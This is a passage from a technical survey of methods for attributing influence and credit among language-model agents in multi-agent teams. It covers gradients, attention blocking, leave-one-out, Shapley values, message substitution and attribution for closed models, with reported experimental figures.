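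In the other models, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning didn't add up to the full effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, their sum fell short by 0.69, so part of the effect required both, as with the two readings in policy B. In Gemma-4-E4B, their sum exceeded the full effect by 0.43, so they were partly redundant, as in policy A. A single score for each part would not show this difference.

A message's influence also depends partly on text outside it. Batra and colleagues swapped labels so that a peer's response, with its wording unchanged, appeared as the receiver's own earlier response. This moved the margin towards that response by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, about 40 times as much as moving the text to another position. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions had a larger effect than calling it a professor rather than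 a member of the public. Gradients with respect to the message's own tokens may change when the label does, but they can't show that the label was responsible.

The influence often appeared as soon as the receiver had read the message. The researchers took agents that changed their answer and forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, the forced answer matched the answer they later switched to 65% of the time after reading peers' messages, compared with 22% in the control condition. The difference was smaller in Llama, at 52% compared with 35%. For such agents, the gap between two answers' log-probabilities just after reading would be a more direct output to differentiate than the probability of the whole written response.

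To find out how the influence travels through the network, the researchers blocked attention to the messages of the peers that disagreed. They compared the drop in the margin with the drop when neutral filler of the same length replaced those messages:

share removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

Blocking every attention layer at every position after the messages removed 132% of the influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma. Batra and colleagues interpret both figures as all of the influence. A share above 100% means that blocking lowered the margin by more than replacing the message with filler did. For example, if a message raised the margin by 2 compared with filler, blocking it in Llama would lower the margin by 2.64. The block itself probably disturbs the model, as grey patches disturb an image classifier.

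In Qwen, the same procedure removed only 80% of the influence, because only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 carry information forward in a running memory that blocking attention doesn't cut off. If blocking disturbs Qwen as well, the true share that bypasses attention could be larger. A gradient has an advantage here because the backward pass runs through both the memory layers and the attention layers.

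Blocking attention only at the position where the model gives its answer removed at most about 30% of the influence. Most of the influence had already passed to intermediate positions, so a map of the final token's attention would not show it.

Attention weights are a still weaker guide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleted sentences one at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and measured how much each deletion shifted the model's answer. For the typical pair of models, one model's attention weights explained less than 1% of the variation in the other's answer shifts. The weights were nevertheless very similar across models, so that several models attend to the same sentence is weak evidence that it affects their answers.

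Strong influence didn't make the groups much more accurate. Compared with a majority vote on the initial answers, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two models, and the result for the third was inconclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than in the control condition.

### Leaving one agent out

Researchers can also remove a whole agent, run the team again and compare the results. This measures the agent's effect on the team's outcome rather than its weight in one receiver's policy, but it doesn't require access to the models' internals. *Agents that Matter* compares two methods, leaving out one agent at a time and calculating Shapley values, in teams of four to six agents working on planning, office work, web research and programming tasks.

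The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the experimenters changed the agents. Leaving one agent out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Agreement was highest when the team had an indispensable member. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50 on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Leaving one out gave those two almost no credit because they were redundant.

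The method used to remove an agent made a larger difference. The researchers tried four methods on a planning game and measured how evenly each one spread credit among the agents, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (every agent gets the same amount). The figures are for teams in which a coordinator assigns the work.

| Change to the agent | Evenness of credit |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.58 |
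| Ask a language model to predict the result of deleting it | 0.42 |
| Replace its model with another | 0.93 |
| Improve its prompt | 0.81 |

Deleting the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, so the coordinator gets most of the credit. Replacing its model instead keeps the role filled, and credit is spread more evenly among the agents. Asking a language model to predict the result took the least compute but was unreliable. On the planning game, 30% to 52% of its predictions were wrong, usually because it predicted success when the team failed.

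When the researchers chose one agent to improve by the effect of deleting it, the teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks. When they chose it by the measured effect of improving its prompt, the teams succeeded on 48.0% with the leave-one-out version and 49.1% with Shapley values. An essential agent may already have a good prompt. Gradient-Based Connections has a similar problem, since a large gradient shows that the receiver's output is sensitive to a message, not that a better prompt would improve the message. Giving GPT-4 the whole chain and letting it decide which prompts to revise may reduce this problem.

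### Deletion changes the rest of the conversation

When an agent is removed from a team, the agents that come after it read a different conversation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this creates a gap between the effect of deleting an agent and the value of what it said, and that repeating the experiment doesn't shrink the gap.

Suppose an agent writes "go" and "wait" equally often, and the team succeeds 90% of the time after "go", 50% after "wait" and 20% after an empty message.

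| Message | Compared with the agent's average message | Compared with an empty message |
|---|---|---|
| "go" | 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| "wait" | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |

Deletion adds 0.5 to both scores, which keeps the two messages in the same order but makes "wait" appear helpful. If another agent's silence does less harm, its scores rise by less, and comparing the two agents becomes misleading. The second column correctly measures the value of having the agent say something instead of nothing, but using it to judge the particular message is an error.

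Chen and colleagues instead propose replacing the message with another. They keep the conversation up to the chosen point, draw an alternative message from the same agent, let the rest of the team continue to the end, and repeat this several times for each alternative. The result is unbiased if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. The method fails if an agent has an unrecorded memory or has changed an outside database that the experimenter can't restore.

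In a team of two agents solving mathematics problems, ranking alternative messages using four continuations each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A network trained on the same data to predict the value of each message reached 0.29. The continuation method was much less useful at the start of a chain of ten agents, where rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.01, because the opening messages made almost no difference to the outcome.

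The same substitution can measure a message's weight in one receiver's policy. The experimenter draws several alternative messages from the sender and records how the receiver's probabilities change, without running the rest of the team. This resembles the influence measure of Jaques and colleagues, but uses a sample of messages instead of a full list of actions. Substituting a message also avoids the unnatural silence that deleting it would create.

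Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to avoid reruns completely because, they argue, each rerun changes the later conversation and adds random variation. In their method, a language model reads one finished conversation and traces which statements support which parts of the final answer. The method then divides the credit using a version of the Shapley value. For a team of three answering medical questions, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values from reruns, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814.

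That is good agreement for the resources used, but it was measured on only one small team. The method also depends on the text showing what influenced each agent. Batra and colleagues found that many of their agents had effectively settled on a new answer before writing the reasoning for it, which is a reason to doubt that the text shows this.

### Models with closed weights

An outsider can't compute gradients for a model available only through a company's interface, but can compute them for an open model and assume that the attributions also hold for the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested that assumption with 11 models, again by deleting sentences from reading questions. For the typical pair, one model's answers explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of the deletions on one model explained only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. When they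 deleted single words, the second figure fell to 17%.

When one sentence clearly settled the question, the open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. For the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. These figures come from deletion, which compares the same change in both models. The two models' gradients could differ more, as with the stand-ins in the robot games.

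Deletion is also possible on the closed model itself, and takes one extra call per message if the company provides the probabilities of the possible answers. With many messages, the number of calls becomes the main difficulty, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few are enough to approximate the effect of deleting each message individually. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their answer probabilities are unavailable. With such a model, an experimenter can still edit a peer's message, run the receiver many times and count how often its answer changes.
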